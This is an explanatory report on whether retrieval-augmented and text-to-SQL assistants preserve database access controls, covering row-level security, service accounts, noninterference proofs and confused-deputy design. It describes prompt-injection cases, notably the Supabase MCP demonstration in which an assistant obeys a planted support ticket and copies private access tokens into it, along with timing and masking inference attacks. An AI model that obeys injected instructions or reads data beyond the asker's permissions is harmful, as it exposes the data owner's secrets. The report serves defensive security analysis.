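# Does a retrieval-augmented generation system inherit the security of its database?

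## Database guarantees and the parts of a retrieval-augmented system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using more than what it learned in training. Software fetches records or passages from a store and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) gives the usual reasons for building a RAG system: the answers rest on outside sources, and the owner can update the system's knowledge by refreshing an index instead of retraining the model.

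Many firms want to connect a retrieval-augmented system to databases they already run, so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language instead of needing a programmer to write queries in SQL, the standard database query language. Those databases have security rules. Whether a rule still applies to the system's answers depends on which component enforces it and whether questions still pass through that component.

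For example, a firm might keep its personnel data in a table called `staff`, with one row for each of its 1,000 employees. The columns hold name, job, manager, salary, date of last raise and bank account. Ana works in HR and may read every row. Ben is a manager and may read the 10 rows for his team. Cleo is an outside contractor who may read no rows, though she can file support tickets. A person's visible set is the part of the data that person may read, and the asker is whoever asks the system a question.

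### What the database enforces

Authentication comes first. A program that connects to PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, names the database user it wants to connect as, and the server checks whether to allow it. This keeps out unauthorized clients and sets the user name for later permission checks. According to PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication*, the active database user name determines access privileges. That name belongs to the connection and may differ from the name of the person using the program.

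Grants protect tables and columns from people who have a valid login but should not have access to the data. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains that, for most kinds of objects, only the owner or a superuser (an administrator exempt from permission checks) has access at first, and everyone else needs a grant. The firm lets Ana and Ben read every column of `staff` except the bank account, and gives Cleo no access. If Ben asks for all columns at once, the server returns the error "permission denied" and no data, so he has to name the columns he may read.

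Row-level security works inside the table. It is a database rule that decides, for each query, which rows the querying identity can see. The firm's rule fits on two lines:

```
CREATE POLICY who_reads ON staff FOR SELECT
  USING (manager = current_user OR current_user = 'ana');
```

Once the owner switches row security on, the server tests the expression in brackets against every row, with `current_user` standing for the name on the connection, and leaves out any row for which the result is not true. As PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* sets out, the test runs before any condition from the user's own query, except that certain functions the database guarantees not to leak information may run first. Ben therefore cannot widen his ten rows by rewording the query. If the owner switches row security on but writes no rule, nobody subject to it gets any rows. Superusers, roles with a special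 bypass attribute and, normally, the table's owner are exempt. A program that connects as one of these gets all 1,000 rows, whoever is using it.

The same queries then give three people different results:

| Who connects | `SELECT name, salary FROM staff` | `SELECT count(*) FROM staff` |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 rows | 1,000 |
| Ben | 10 rows | 10 |
| Cleo | permission denied | permission denied |

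Cleo learns that there is a table she may not read. If an administrator had granted her access to it by mistake, she would get zero rows, because no row lists her as manager. Ben gets ten rows, with no sign of the other 990. Counts must also exclude hidden rows. Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies*, which documents the same kind of rule in a commercial cloud data warehouse, warns that simple counts and maximums may become slower under a policy, because the system has to calculate them from the permitted rows instead of using stored totals. The ideal is noninterference, which means that changing data hidden from a person never changes what that person observes. Real databases fall a little short of it. For example, PostgreSQL lets uniqueness checks bypass row security, so a user who may add rows could learn from a rejected duplicate that a hidden row exists.

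A view is a stored query that people read as if it were a table. The firm can give all employees a view that shows only names and jobs, without giving them access to the table itself. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the table with owner's rights (the permissions of the role that created the view) rather than caller's rights (the permissions of the person using it).

Masking is weaker because it leaves the column readable and changes only what the query result displays. In Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking*, a feature of SQL Server, a masked e-mail address appears as its first letter and a row of X's, and a fully masked salary appears as zero, while the stored values stay the same. The database applies the mask for users who lack permission to see the unmasked data. Masking is meant to prevent accidental exposure, and Microsoft says it does not stop someone who sets out to infer the values.

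Encryption at rest is meant to protect data if someone steals the drive. The operating system or the disk layer usually handles it, without involving the query engine. PostgreSQL's *Encryption Options* points out that disk encryption gives no protection while the file system is mounted, because the operating system then provides an unencrypted view of the data. The file system is mounted whenever the database is running, so encryption at rest doesn't control which rows a user gets, even if a firm cites it as a safeguard for its AI assistant.

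An audit log lets an investigator find out later who did what, but it doesn't directly prevent anything. pgAudit, an add-on for PostgreSQL, records each statement and the tables it touched. A typical configuration also records the time and the database user name, and optionally the number of rows. pgAudit doesn't record the returned values, and it can't reliably audit superusers. The log is meant for investigating insiders who misuse their legitimate access, and it helps only if the user name can be traced to a person.

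Apart from the log, these are all checks by ordinary code, which gives the same result every time for the same identity, data and settings. This is called deterministic enforcement. Neither the user's wording nor the behaviour of a language model later in the system changes the result.

### A question answered from documents

Ben asks the firm's new assistant, "When did Dana last get a raise?" The firm has two employees named Dana, one on Ben's team and one in finance.

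If the assistant works from documents, most of the data handling happens before Ben types anything. An indexing program reads the firm's sources, which here are the 1,000 personnel records written out as text and the support tickets, including Cleo's. It cuts the text into chunks, passages that software can search and retrieve separately. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The embeddings go into a vector index, which returns the chunks closest in meaning to a question. Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes searches through billions of vectors built from an organisation's content.

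By this point the firm has copied its personnel data twice, as chunks and as embeddings, into a store where the rule `who_reads` does not apply unless somebody rebuilds it there. The indexing program reads the data under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. That account needs broad access, because an index built under Ben's name would hold only ten records. If an outside company runs the embedding model, it has received the text of every record. Carlay's *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, which draws on security reviews for public agencies, describes an index with weaker permissions than its source as a "less well-governed copy" of an agency's most sensitive content.

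Ben has logged in, so the assistant has his name when he asks his question. It turns the question into an embedding and searches the index, but the search often runs under the assistant's own service account, so the identity changes a second time. Carlay recounts running two queries side by side from one agency's AI application. Both succeeded, and neither included any information about who had asked. He calls this the deepest flaw he keeps finding, though his account is one practitioner's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is. His explanation is believable, since a single account is the easiest way to get a prototype working.

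The index returns the chunks closest in meaning to the question, whether or not the asker may read them. The record of the Dana in finance may be as close to the question as the record of the Dana who works for Ben. A careful design stores each document or chunk with an access control list (ACL) of who may read it, and leaves out whatever the asker may not read. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Copilot, works this way, showing users only organisational data they have at least permission to view.

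Next the assistant joins the developer's instructions, Ben's question and the retrieved chunks into one text, called the context, which is everything the model receives before it writes an answer. This text contains another copy of the chunks, and whoever hosts the model can read it. Palanisamy and colleagues list the exposure of questions and retrieved passages to the service provider among the main limitations of cloud-hosted systems. The model then writes a one-sentence answer for Ben. If the firm keeps chat histories or records model traffic, the question, the chunks and the answer are stored there too.

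Outsiders can act along most of this route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide it into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered response, and sort published attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. Of 64 attack studies, 42 examine attacks that start with material planted before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence studies address that point. These figures are counts of studies, not break-ins, but document intake appears neglected.

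### A question turned into SQL

The other main design leaves the data in the database. In text-to-SQL, the model receives the question and a description of the tables and translates the question into a query, which the database then runs. For Ben the query might be:

```
SELECT last_raise FROM staff WHERE name = 'Dana';
```

Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* is a commercial product of this kind. Its model works from a metadata file that contains table and column names, data types and written descriptions. The SQL it produces runs in the customer's own warehouse under role-based access control, which grants permissions to roles and assigns roles to people.

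The result depends on the identity under which the query reaches the database. If the connection uses Ben's identity, `who_reads` applies and the query returns one date. If it uses a service account with broad rights, the same line of SQL returns the dates for both Danas, though the model has made no error in either case.

Text-to-SQL copies much less data because it keeps no standing duplicate of the table, but it can still make small copies. Snowflake's *Semantic View Autopilot* offers to add sample values from each column to the description, because they make the generated queries more accurate. If a firm accepts the offer for its salary column, some real salaries go into material meant for the model, whoever is asking. The choice of model can also give another company access to data. In a version of the product that allowed a model hosted by Microsoft, Snowflake noted that choosing it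 sent metadata and prompts, but nothing else, outside Snowflake's boundary. That assurance covers only the writing of the query. If an assistant also has the model word the result, so that Ben reads "Dana last got a raise in March" instead of a bare date, it must send the returned rows to the model, and the company that hosts the model then receives personnel data. The worded answer is also another copy of the data, outside the table and its rules.

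### Fixed queries and open ones

Ben's firm has probably had a web page for years where managers can look up raises. A programmer wrote its query once:

```
SELECT last_raise FROM staff WHERE name = ? AND manager = ?;
```

The page fills the first gap with whatever Ben types and the second with his login name. Programmers call this a parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types SQL into a form field and the database runs it. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the database engine can never interpret input passed as a parameter as an instruction.

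The web page may well connect under a service account that can read all 1,000 rows. This does little harm because the only query the page sends has Ben's name in it. Much of what the firm thinks of as its database security is therefore in the application's list of queries, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon.

When a model writes the SQL instead of an application page, the database no longer receives only a fixed list of queries. Grants and row-level rules still apply to any query, provided the connection identifies the right user. Masking is much less effective, since Microsoft designed it for "a set of predefined queries used by the application". In Microsoft's example of a query outside that set, a user who sees every salary as zero asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001. The query returns two names, each with a salary of 0, and the user now knows what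 both people earn. This used to require direct access to the database and some SQL, but with a text-to-SQL assistant a question may be enough. Carlay adds that AI applications can produce valid SQL that nobody planned for, such as statements that select everything or explore the structure of the database.

### Prompt injection

Retrieved text can also change what the model does. Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. A user can type it in directly; in the indirect form, someone with no access to the system leaves it where the software will pick it up. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because a model takes in its whole context as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's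 instructions and the candidate's CV arrive in the same form, and no mechanism like the parameterised query keeps them apart. He therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. He expects that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners surveyed by OWASP, a non-profit for software security, ranked it first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, although there are few recorded cases. In the personnel example, Cleo could inject a prompt through her support ticket. She is not allowed to read any row of `staff`, but the indexing program reads what she writes, and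 a chunk of it can end up in the context when Ana, who is allowed to read all 1,000 rows, asks the assistant a question.

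## The argument that the guarantees carry over

The main argument that a retrieval-augmented system inherits the security of its database is that a prompt injection can change what the model does with its context but can't add a record that the software never fetched. Suppose Ben isn't allowed to see the salary of Dana, who works in finance. If the software gives the model only the rows Ben may read, the answer he gets can't disclose her salary, whatever the model does. The model might make up a figure, but that figure wouldn't depend on what she earns.

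The requirement has to be noninterference, which means that her salary must make no difference to anything Ben receives. Keeping the salary out of the text isn't enough, because an assistant could give Ben long answers when she earns more than 80,000 and short ones when she earns less, and Ben could learn to infer her salary range from the length.

### Noninterference

The formal definition is more than forty years old. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated it for groups of users: one group does not interfere with another if what the first group does "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". They modelled a system as a machine that has a state, takes commands from users and shows each user an output that depends on the state. Let `w` be any history of commands, and let `w without G` be the same history after deleting every command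 that came from the group G. Then G does not interfere with user u if, for every `w`:

```
what u sees after w  =  what u sees after (w without G)
```

Suppose Ana recorded a raise this morning for the Dana in finance. If Ana's work on hidden rows does not interfere with Ben, his screen looks the same as it would if she had never recorded the raise. The definition also covers whether something exists. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with a certain user. The system must then keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, even after someone has created it.

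Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition of noninterference to apply to databases and message systems as well as operating systems. SRI, the institute where they worked, credits the theory with giving military multilevel security a formal basis. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) shows that a definition of data confidentiality for databases is an instance of noninterference.

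The 1982 definition doesn't quite fit language models, because it compares single outputs and a model's output varies by chance. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides, uses a cipher to illustrate the problem. One user writes a secret message, the system scrambles it with another user's random string, and a third user sees only the result. If the string is truly random, the third user learns nothing about the message. But the message still changes the output, so the system fails the definition.

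Comparing probabilities solves this. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, consider two datasets that look the same to a given set of users. A system is noninterfering if, for any question, every possible output is equally likely with either dataset. The cipher meets this definition, and so does an assistant whose wording varies from run to run, provided the variation does not depend on hidden data. Wutschitz and colleagues call this protection "perfect secrecy".

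### The proof

Let D be the database, u the asker and q the question. V(D, u) is u's visible set. Let z be everything else the system draws on, including the model's weights, the developer's instructions and the chat so far, and let r be the random numbers the system uses. The software selects some records K from the visible set, and the model writes the answer:

```
K      = select(q, V(D, u), z, r)
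answer = model(q, K, z, r)
```

Take a second database, D′, which differs from D only in data that u may not read, so that V(D, u) = V(D′, u). Suppose that z is the same in both cases and that r does not depend on hidden data. For any fixed value of r, `select` gets the same inputs with D as with D′, so it returns the same K. The model then also gets the same inputs and writes the same answer word for word. Since each value of r has the same probability in both cases, so does every possible answer, which is noninterference. In a longer conversation, the first exchange leaves z the same in both cases, so the same argument applies to the second exchange and to each one after it.

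Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove almost the same theorem for personal archives and describe it as a standard argument. The proof is easy, but the result matters because it holds for any function used as the model. The model may perform badly, or an attacker may have trained it, as long as the training did not use the firm's hidden records. It may also follow instructions in Cleo's support ticket. If Ben is allowed to read that ticket, the ticket is in his visible set in both databases and has the same effect in both. Even if Cleo controlled the model entirely, its answers to Ben would not depend on what the Dana in finance earns.

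Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a much more general result. They designed a small programming language for AI agents in which every value carries a label showing whether it is secret and whether it comes from an untrusted source. The labels follow the data through every step, including code that the model writes and the program then runs. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language. The version for secrets holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs. By design, the guarantee still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes.

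*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, argues that verifying the user's identity only before retrieval is no longer enough, because a document that anyone may read can contain planted instructions that lead the model to carry out unauthorised operations. The attack is real, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because a planted instruction can't put a hidden salary into an answer written only from rows Ben may read. It can make his answer false, and it can do worse if the model can send e-mail or run further queries under a more powerful account. The objection therefore matters most where the model can act with someone else's authority, or where its output goes to someone other than the asker.

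Strict filtering doesn't have to make a system less useful, either. Wutschitz and colleagues had GPT-3, now a very old model, predict the abstracts of scientific articles from their opening words. They treated each article's authors as users who could read only their own papers. They scored the predictions by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real text better. Given the first tenth of each abstract in a set of Elsevier articles, the public model alone scored 10.9. A version trained further on everyone's articles, ignoring permissions, scored 10.6. The public model scored 9.7 when it could retrieve passages only from the authors' other papers. The task is artificial, but in this case the design that enforced permissions also predicted better.

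### The premises

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems. They found that leaks can start at many points along the route, and that few of the papers say explicitly which kind of leak they are trying to prevent. The proof helps here, because each of its steps depends on something that a firm can check. It needs five premises:

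1. The query carries the asker's permissions. The u in V(D, u) has to be Ben. If the software runs the search under a service account, the proof still works, but it protects only what the service account may not read, which may be nothing.
2. The check covers the copy that the software searches. The proof has a single D, while a firm with a table and a vector index has two stores, and each needs the rule.
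3. Nothing else the model draws on depends on hidden data. This is the assumption that z is the same in both cases. It fails if the firm trained the model on its personnel records, or if a cache gives Ben an answer written for Ana. Alpay and Alpay add that the theorem fails if hidden text influences which permitted records the search selects, and that checking only the final prompt would miss this.
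4. Enforcement does not rest on the model's compliance. Ordinary code has to remove the hidden rows before the model receives anything. If the prompt contains all 1,000 rows and an instruction to mention only Ben's ten, the model has received D instead of V(D, u).
5. The answer reaches only people entitled to its sources. The proof is about what the asker sees. If Ana asks a question and the assistant e-mails the answer to Cleo, the software should have used only records that both of them may read. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want systems to check every participant in this way.

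Developers may be tempted to give up the fourth premise because telling a model the rules takes less work than building a filter. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tests how well models follow access rules, illustrates the risk with a model that correctly gives a clinician a medical summary but also gives it to an office clerk who shouldn't see it.

Alpay and Alpay compared labelling with removal in a small experiment. They wrote 32 fictional cases, each with a record that settled a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone had authorised a registration. They added one or five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted the record, and told the model to give priority to original statements. When labels showed the source of every item, a single contradictory summary changed 19 of 64 answers, and the number of correct answers fell from 45 to 34. No answers changed when ordinary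 code removed the summaries before the prompt reached the model.

Alpay and Alpay point out that the prompts were identical with and without the added summaries, so the zero is not evidence that the model had learned to resist them. Their model was tiny by current standards, with about half a billion parameters, and a current model might show far fewer than 19 changes out of 64. But with removal, any model that gives the same answer to the same prompt would show zero changes.

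All five premises take the visible set as given. Wutschitz and colleagues likewise assume that the access labels are correct. If an administrator lets Ben read the whole table by mistake, V(D, Ben) is the whole table, and the theorem allows the assistant to reveal any of it to him. The assistant then inherits the database's mistake and makes it easier for Ben to come across data he was not meant to see.

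### Inference and audit

Even when all five premises hold, the theorem leaves out two things that people expect from a secure database.

The theorem doesn't protect against inference from permitted data, which Goguen and Meseguer excluded from the start. Suppose Ben may read the salaries of his ten staff and a payroll total that covers those ten and one colleague. He can work out the colleague's salary by subtraction. Changing that salary also changes the total, so the databases before and after the change have different visible sets, and the theorem applies only to databases whose visible sets are the same.

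The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate record of access. It concerns what Ben sees, and the log is for someone else to read. An assistant could meet every condition of the proof while recording all questions under one program's name, or recording none.

### Response times, counts and refusals

One objection to the proof is that it treats the answer only as text, although Ben can also see how long the answer took, how many results came back, and whether the system refused.

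Strong evidence supports the objection. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) describes an attack on PostgreSQL's row-level security that succeeds while the security is working correctly. The attack uses an exception that lets certain trusted functions, including simple comparisons, run before the row rule. The database may therefore use an index to find every row that matches a user's condition before discarding the rows that the user may not see. The result is correct, but checking a hidden row takes time, so a query that matches one runs slightly longer than a query that matches nothing.

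Earlier researchers had used this delay to test whether a particular value existed. Espiritu and Cash used it to test whether any value fell within a range. An attacker can ask whether any identity number falls in the lower half of the possible range, keep halving the range that contains one, and find one number among a billion in about 30 steps. In their test, an ordinary database user, playing a doctor entitled to see one clinic's patients, recovered 99.99% of a million identity numbers in two and a half hours, using about 40 million queries. Espiritu and Cash then pieced together the full records of 100,000 patients in a little over an hour, without errors.

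This weakness exists in the database even without a model, so an assistant that queries the database could inherit it. The assistant would probably make the attack harder. At one question a second, 40 million questions would take about 15 months, and variation in the model's writing time would add noise to the attacker's timing measurements. This is a guess, because Espiritu and Cash did not test their attack through an assistant. However, recovering a single number takes only about 60 queries, and an assistant that displayed the running time of its SQL would give the attacker a measurement without that noise.

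The proof can accommodate the objection if "answer" means everything Ben can observe. Each observation must then come from the visible set alone, which is much harder for the software to ensure. Espiritu and Cash achieved this for timing in their hospital example. They rebuilt the index to sort patients by clinic first, and rewrote the row rule so that the database could use that order. Searches then went only through the user's own clinic, and the attacker's guesses were right about half the time, no better than chance. When they made only one of the two changes, the attack still worked perfectly. The remedy suits simple rules like this one, but may not be available when the rule depends on complicated conditions in each row.

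Counts can leak in a similar way. If a search finds ten passages and a filter removes seven, Ben can infer from the message "showing 3 of 10 results" that seven hidden passages match his question. Refusals can leak too. Garby and colleagues found a case in CaMeL, an earlier defence for AI agents, where whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, revealing one bit of it. A retry loop outside the protected part of the program allowed repeated attempts, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

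### A test with two databases

The firm can turn the definition of noninterference into a test. It makes two copies of `staff` that differ only in rows hidden from Ben. The second copy changes the salary and date of last raise for the Dana in finance and adds a few invented employees outside Ben's team. The firm builds a separate index and separate caches from each copy. A tester then logs in as Ben and asks both systems the same questions. If anyone can match the answers to the right copy more often than by guessing, the system leaks.

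A model may word the same answer differently each time, so two different answers prove nothing by themselves. If the system allows it, the tester can fix the random numbers, and then any difference needs another explanation. Otherwise the tester has to repeat each question many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears. Searching the answers for the planted values takes less work, but it misses disguised leaks, such as an attack described by Bhatt and colleagues in which an e-mail assistant reveals revenue of $7 million by proposing a meeting on 7 May.

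One confirmed leak is enough to fail the system. A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose each question leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leaks in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000. The largest p that still gives this a 5% chance is:

```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a leak, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only leak rates above about 0.3%. If staff ask 10,000 questions a day, a rate just under that limit means about 30 leaks a day. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one leak a day would take about 30,000 trials without a leak, and lowering it to one a year would take about 11 million.

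These figures are optimistic, because test questions are rarely independent. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in their language against a benchmark of prompt injections. In one category it resisted all 291 attacks, but the 95% interval they report for its success rate is 96.2% to 100%. The 291 runs were 97 cases repeated three times, and the interval is as wide as 97 independent trials would give. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will actually ask. Attackers search for a question that works, so an absence of failures on ordinary questions is very weak evidence that a system resists attacks.

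### Deterministic and probabilistic assurance

A firm that relies on a model to keep secrets, or on a classifier to spot planted instructions, can at best estimate how often that defence will fail. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft call such defences "fundamentally probabilistic" and argue that only deterministic access control can reliably prevent leaks to unauthorised people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) is more open to combining the two kinds of defence, but warns that relying on probabilistic detectors and model decisions can weaken the guarantees.

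With deterministic enforcement, the guarantee depends mainly on whether its premises are true. Engineers can check directly which identity the connection uses, whether the row rule applies to that identity, and what else goes into the prompt. Because the filter ignores wording, an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing a question. A leak rate measured on one model may not hold for its replacement, but the guarantee carries over because the proof assumes nothing about the model except that hidden data did not influence it.

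Deterministic code can still be wrong. Goguen and Meseguer warned that someone has to verify both that the design satisfies the policy and that the code satisfies the design. But deterministic code usually fails in the same way every time, which makes the fault easier to find. For example, if the assistant connects under an exempt account, the two-database test can expose the fault on Ben's first question about Dana, when the model reports both raises.

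## Whose permissions the query runs with

The proof protects the Dana in finance only if the software works out the visible set from Ben's permissions. Most assistants also have permissions of their own, and such a program can use the wrong ones when working for someone else, even if its code has no bugs.

### The confused deputy

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a fault about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to save usage statistics in a system directory, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records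 because it had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the system directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two.

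Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

An assistant with a service account is in the compiler's position. Ben supplies a question where the customer supplied a file name, and the database checks the assistant's permissions, not Ben's. Ben's question about Dana is honest, so this can happen without an attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of programs free of such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, the counterpart of noninterference, which requires that untrusted input not affect trusted data.

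### Three ways to run Ben's query

Suppose the assistant connects to the database under a shared service account named `assistant`. If the account is an ordinary one, the rule `who_reads` lets it read no rows, because no employee has a manager called `assistant`, and so the assistant can't answer anything. The developer's quickest fix is to exempt the account from row-level security. The assistant then works for everybody, so Ben gets the dates for both Danas, and so does Cleo if the firm lets her open the assistant.

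With owner's rights, Ben connects under his own name and calls a function. The database checks whether he may call it, then reads `staff` with the permissions of the function's owner. Inside such a function in PostgreSQL, `current_user` is the owner's name, so a row rule that uses it checks the owner's name instead of Ben's. The data Ben gets depends on how the programmer wrote the function.

With caller's rights, the function runs with Ben's permissions if the assistant has passed his identity to the database. `who_reads` then tests for his name, and he gets one date.

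| Arrangement | Permissions used to read `staff` | Ben asks about Dana | Cleo asks about Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, exempt from the row rule | The assistant's | Two dates | Two dates |
| Function with owner's rights that searches the whole table | The function owner's | Two dates | Permission denied, unless she may call the function |
| Function with caller's rights, identity passed through | The asker's | One date | Permission denied |

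Owner's rights are useful when the firm wants Ben to know the average salary for a job without reading the individual salaries. A function with owner's rights can calculate the average and return only that number, while the same function with caller's rights would average only the rows Ben may read. This is safe as long as the function does one narrow thing, but a search function that returns any record matching any question exposes nearly everything its owner can read.

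Caller's rights carry the opposite risk, because a program that runs with the permissions of a powerful person can misuse all of them. Hardy notes that Trojan horses work this way. Snowflake's *Restricted caller’s rights* documents a compromise in which an administrator limits which of the caller's permissions a program may use:

```
usable permissions = caller's permissions ∩ permissions allowed to the program
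```

If Ana may read and change salaries but the administrator allows the assistant only to read them, the assistant can't change a salary when Ana uses it. This limit helps only if the administrator keeps the assistant's permissions narrow. Snowflake's *High-level caller privileges* warns that a program with the broadest allowance can perform sensitive operations across the account when a top administrator runs it.

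### A search service over a masked column

Cyera's *Unexpected behavior in Snowflake’s Cortex AI* (2025) describes how owner's rights can affect Cortex Search, the Snowflake service that builds and queries a search index for RAG applications. Cyera sells data-security software, and its example is a demonstration rather than a report of a real breach.

1. A masking policy hides the values in a table of salaries from everyone except administrators. An analyst who queries the table sees asterisks.
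2. An administrator creates a search service over the table while using the account's most powerful role. That role can read the real values, so they go into the index.
3. The administrator lets the analyst use the service, perhaps assuming that searches will run with the analyst's own permissions.
4. The analyst searches for the same records through the service and gets the real salaries.

The leak can happen without a language model. The masking policy still works on the table, but the search bypasses it, and the analyst can search without permission to read the table. Rules that restrict access to rows have the same problem. Snowflake's *查询 Cortex Search 服务*, the Chinese edition of its guide to querying the service, warns that a search can return rows that the user's own role can't read in the source table.

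One reason for Snowflake's design, Cyera suggests, is that owner's rights could give people access to selected columns without access to the whole table. Buchhorn, in *Getting Started with Access Controls for RAGs (Cortex Search)*, a guide for Snowflake's developers, gives the reasons as speed and consistency with other Snowflake objects. His workaround is to let only the application use the search service. The application looks up the visitor's role in a session with the visitor's permissions, then searches in another session with the owner's permissions, using a filter for that role. It adds the filter on the server, where the visitor can't change it. As in Tymshare's repair, the program has two authorities and the programmer must choose the right one each time.

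Cyera reports that Snowflake promptly clarified its documentation and planned to add a caller's-rights option for some uses and clearer warnings for administrators. According to Snowflake's *All release notes*, an option that applies each caller's row and masking policies to Cortex Search entered public preview on 17 November 2026, almost 19 months after Cyera's post. Snowflake's *Cortex Search* still describes searches as running with owner's rights. According to Snowflake's *CREATE CORTEX SEARCH SERVICE*, the new option is off by default and requires a primary key, meaning columns that uniquely identify each row. Snowflake enforces the inherited policies only for searches through two SQL functions, not for those through the Python interface, which it uses in its own example application. A firm that switches the option on without changing its chatbot's code could therefore wrongly believe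 it has closed the gap.

A row rule's effect can also depend on whether it checks the user or the role. Snowflake explains that apps built with Streamlit, a tool for making simple web apps, run with owner's rights. `CURRENT_USER` can still identify the visitor if an administrator grants the app's owner an extra permission, but `CURRENT_ROLE` always returns the owner's role. If the firm's rule admitted anyone in the HR role, and HR owned the app, every visitor would pass. Snowflake (2026) has since added a preview feature that lets some of these apps run with the viewer's permissions, although one app may combine connections that use the owner's permissions with connections that use the viewer's.

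Since July 2026, Databricks, another data-platform company, has applied certain row filters and column masks to the person running the query when that person reads a table through a view or function. *Upcoming change to ABAC policy evaluation for tables accessed through views* attributes this change to customer complaints that the earlier model was hard to reason about.

### A support ticket and an exempt role

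A shared account does more damage when the assistant can also write to the database. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a 2025 demonstration by a team called General Analysis. Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases for software developers. Its MCP server lets an AI assistant run queries on those databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other software.

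In the demonstration, a developer asks Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in assistant, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database under a role that bypasses all row-level security. An attacker has filed a ticket containing instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant follows the instructions, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens. In the personnel example, Cleo could obtain salaries the same way if the assistant could write to her ticket.

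Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through an MCP server. It also wrote that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which stays fully enforced, though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. This is correct, but it should give customers little reassurance, because PostgreSQL lets a role that is exempt from row-level security read every row.

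By then Supabase had added a read-only mode, a way to limit the assistant to one project, and controls over which tools it could use. Read-only mode would have stopped this version of the attack by preventing the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read them. Tiny Core Studios' *Supabase MCP shows the real permission problem for agentic tools* (2026) describes the mode as running queries through a read-only database user, so the queries still don't run with the permissions of the person asking.

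Supabase also tried to make the model resist instructions inside query results. It wrapped the results in warnings not to follow them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk without removing it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It now advises developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data and to keep approving each action by hand, though it expects people to tire of that. It also planned a version of the server that uses a customer's existing permissions and row rules, which, of all these measures, deals most directly with whose permissions the query runs with.

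### How a system passes identity through

The cleanest method is token exchange. When Ben logs in, the firm's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, gives the assistant a signed token that names him. The assistant sends this token back with its own credentials to request another for the database. The provider checks that the assistant may act for Ben and issues a short-lived token that still names him but works only for the database. The database verifies the signature, expiry time and intended recipient, then runs the query as Ben.

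The assistant shouldn't forward Ben's original token to the database. If the database accepted tokens meant for other services, any service Ben logged in to could use his token to read personnel data.

The new token works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities, since the authority arrives with the request. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents in general. Semgrep sells security software, but the argument follows from Hardy's. But the token is broader than a capability for a single file, because it covers everything Ben may read in the database.

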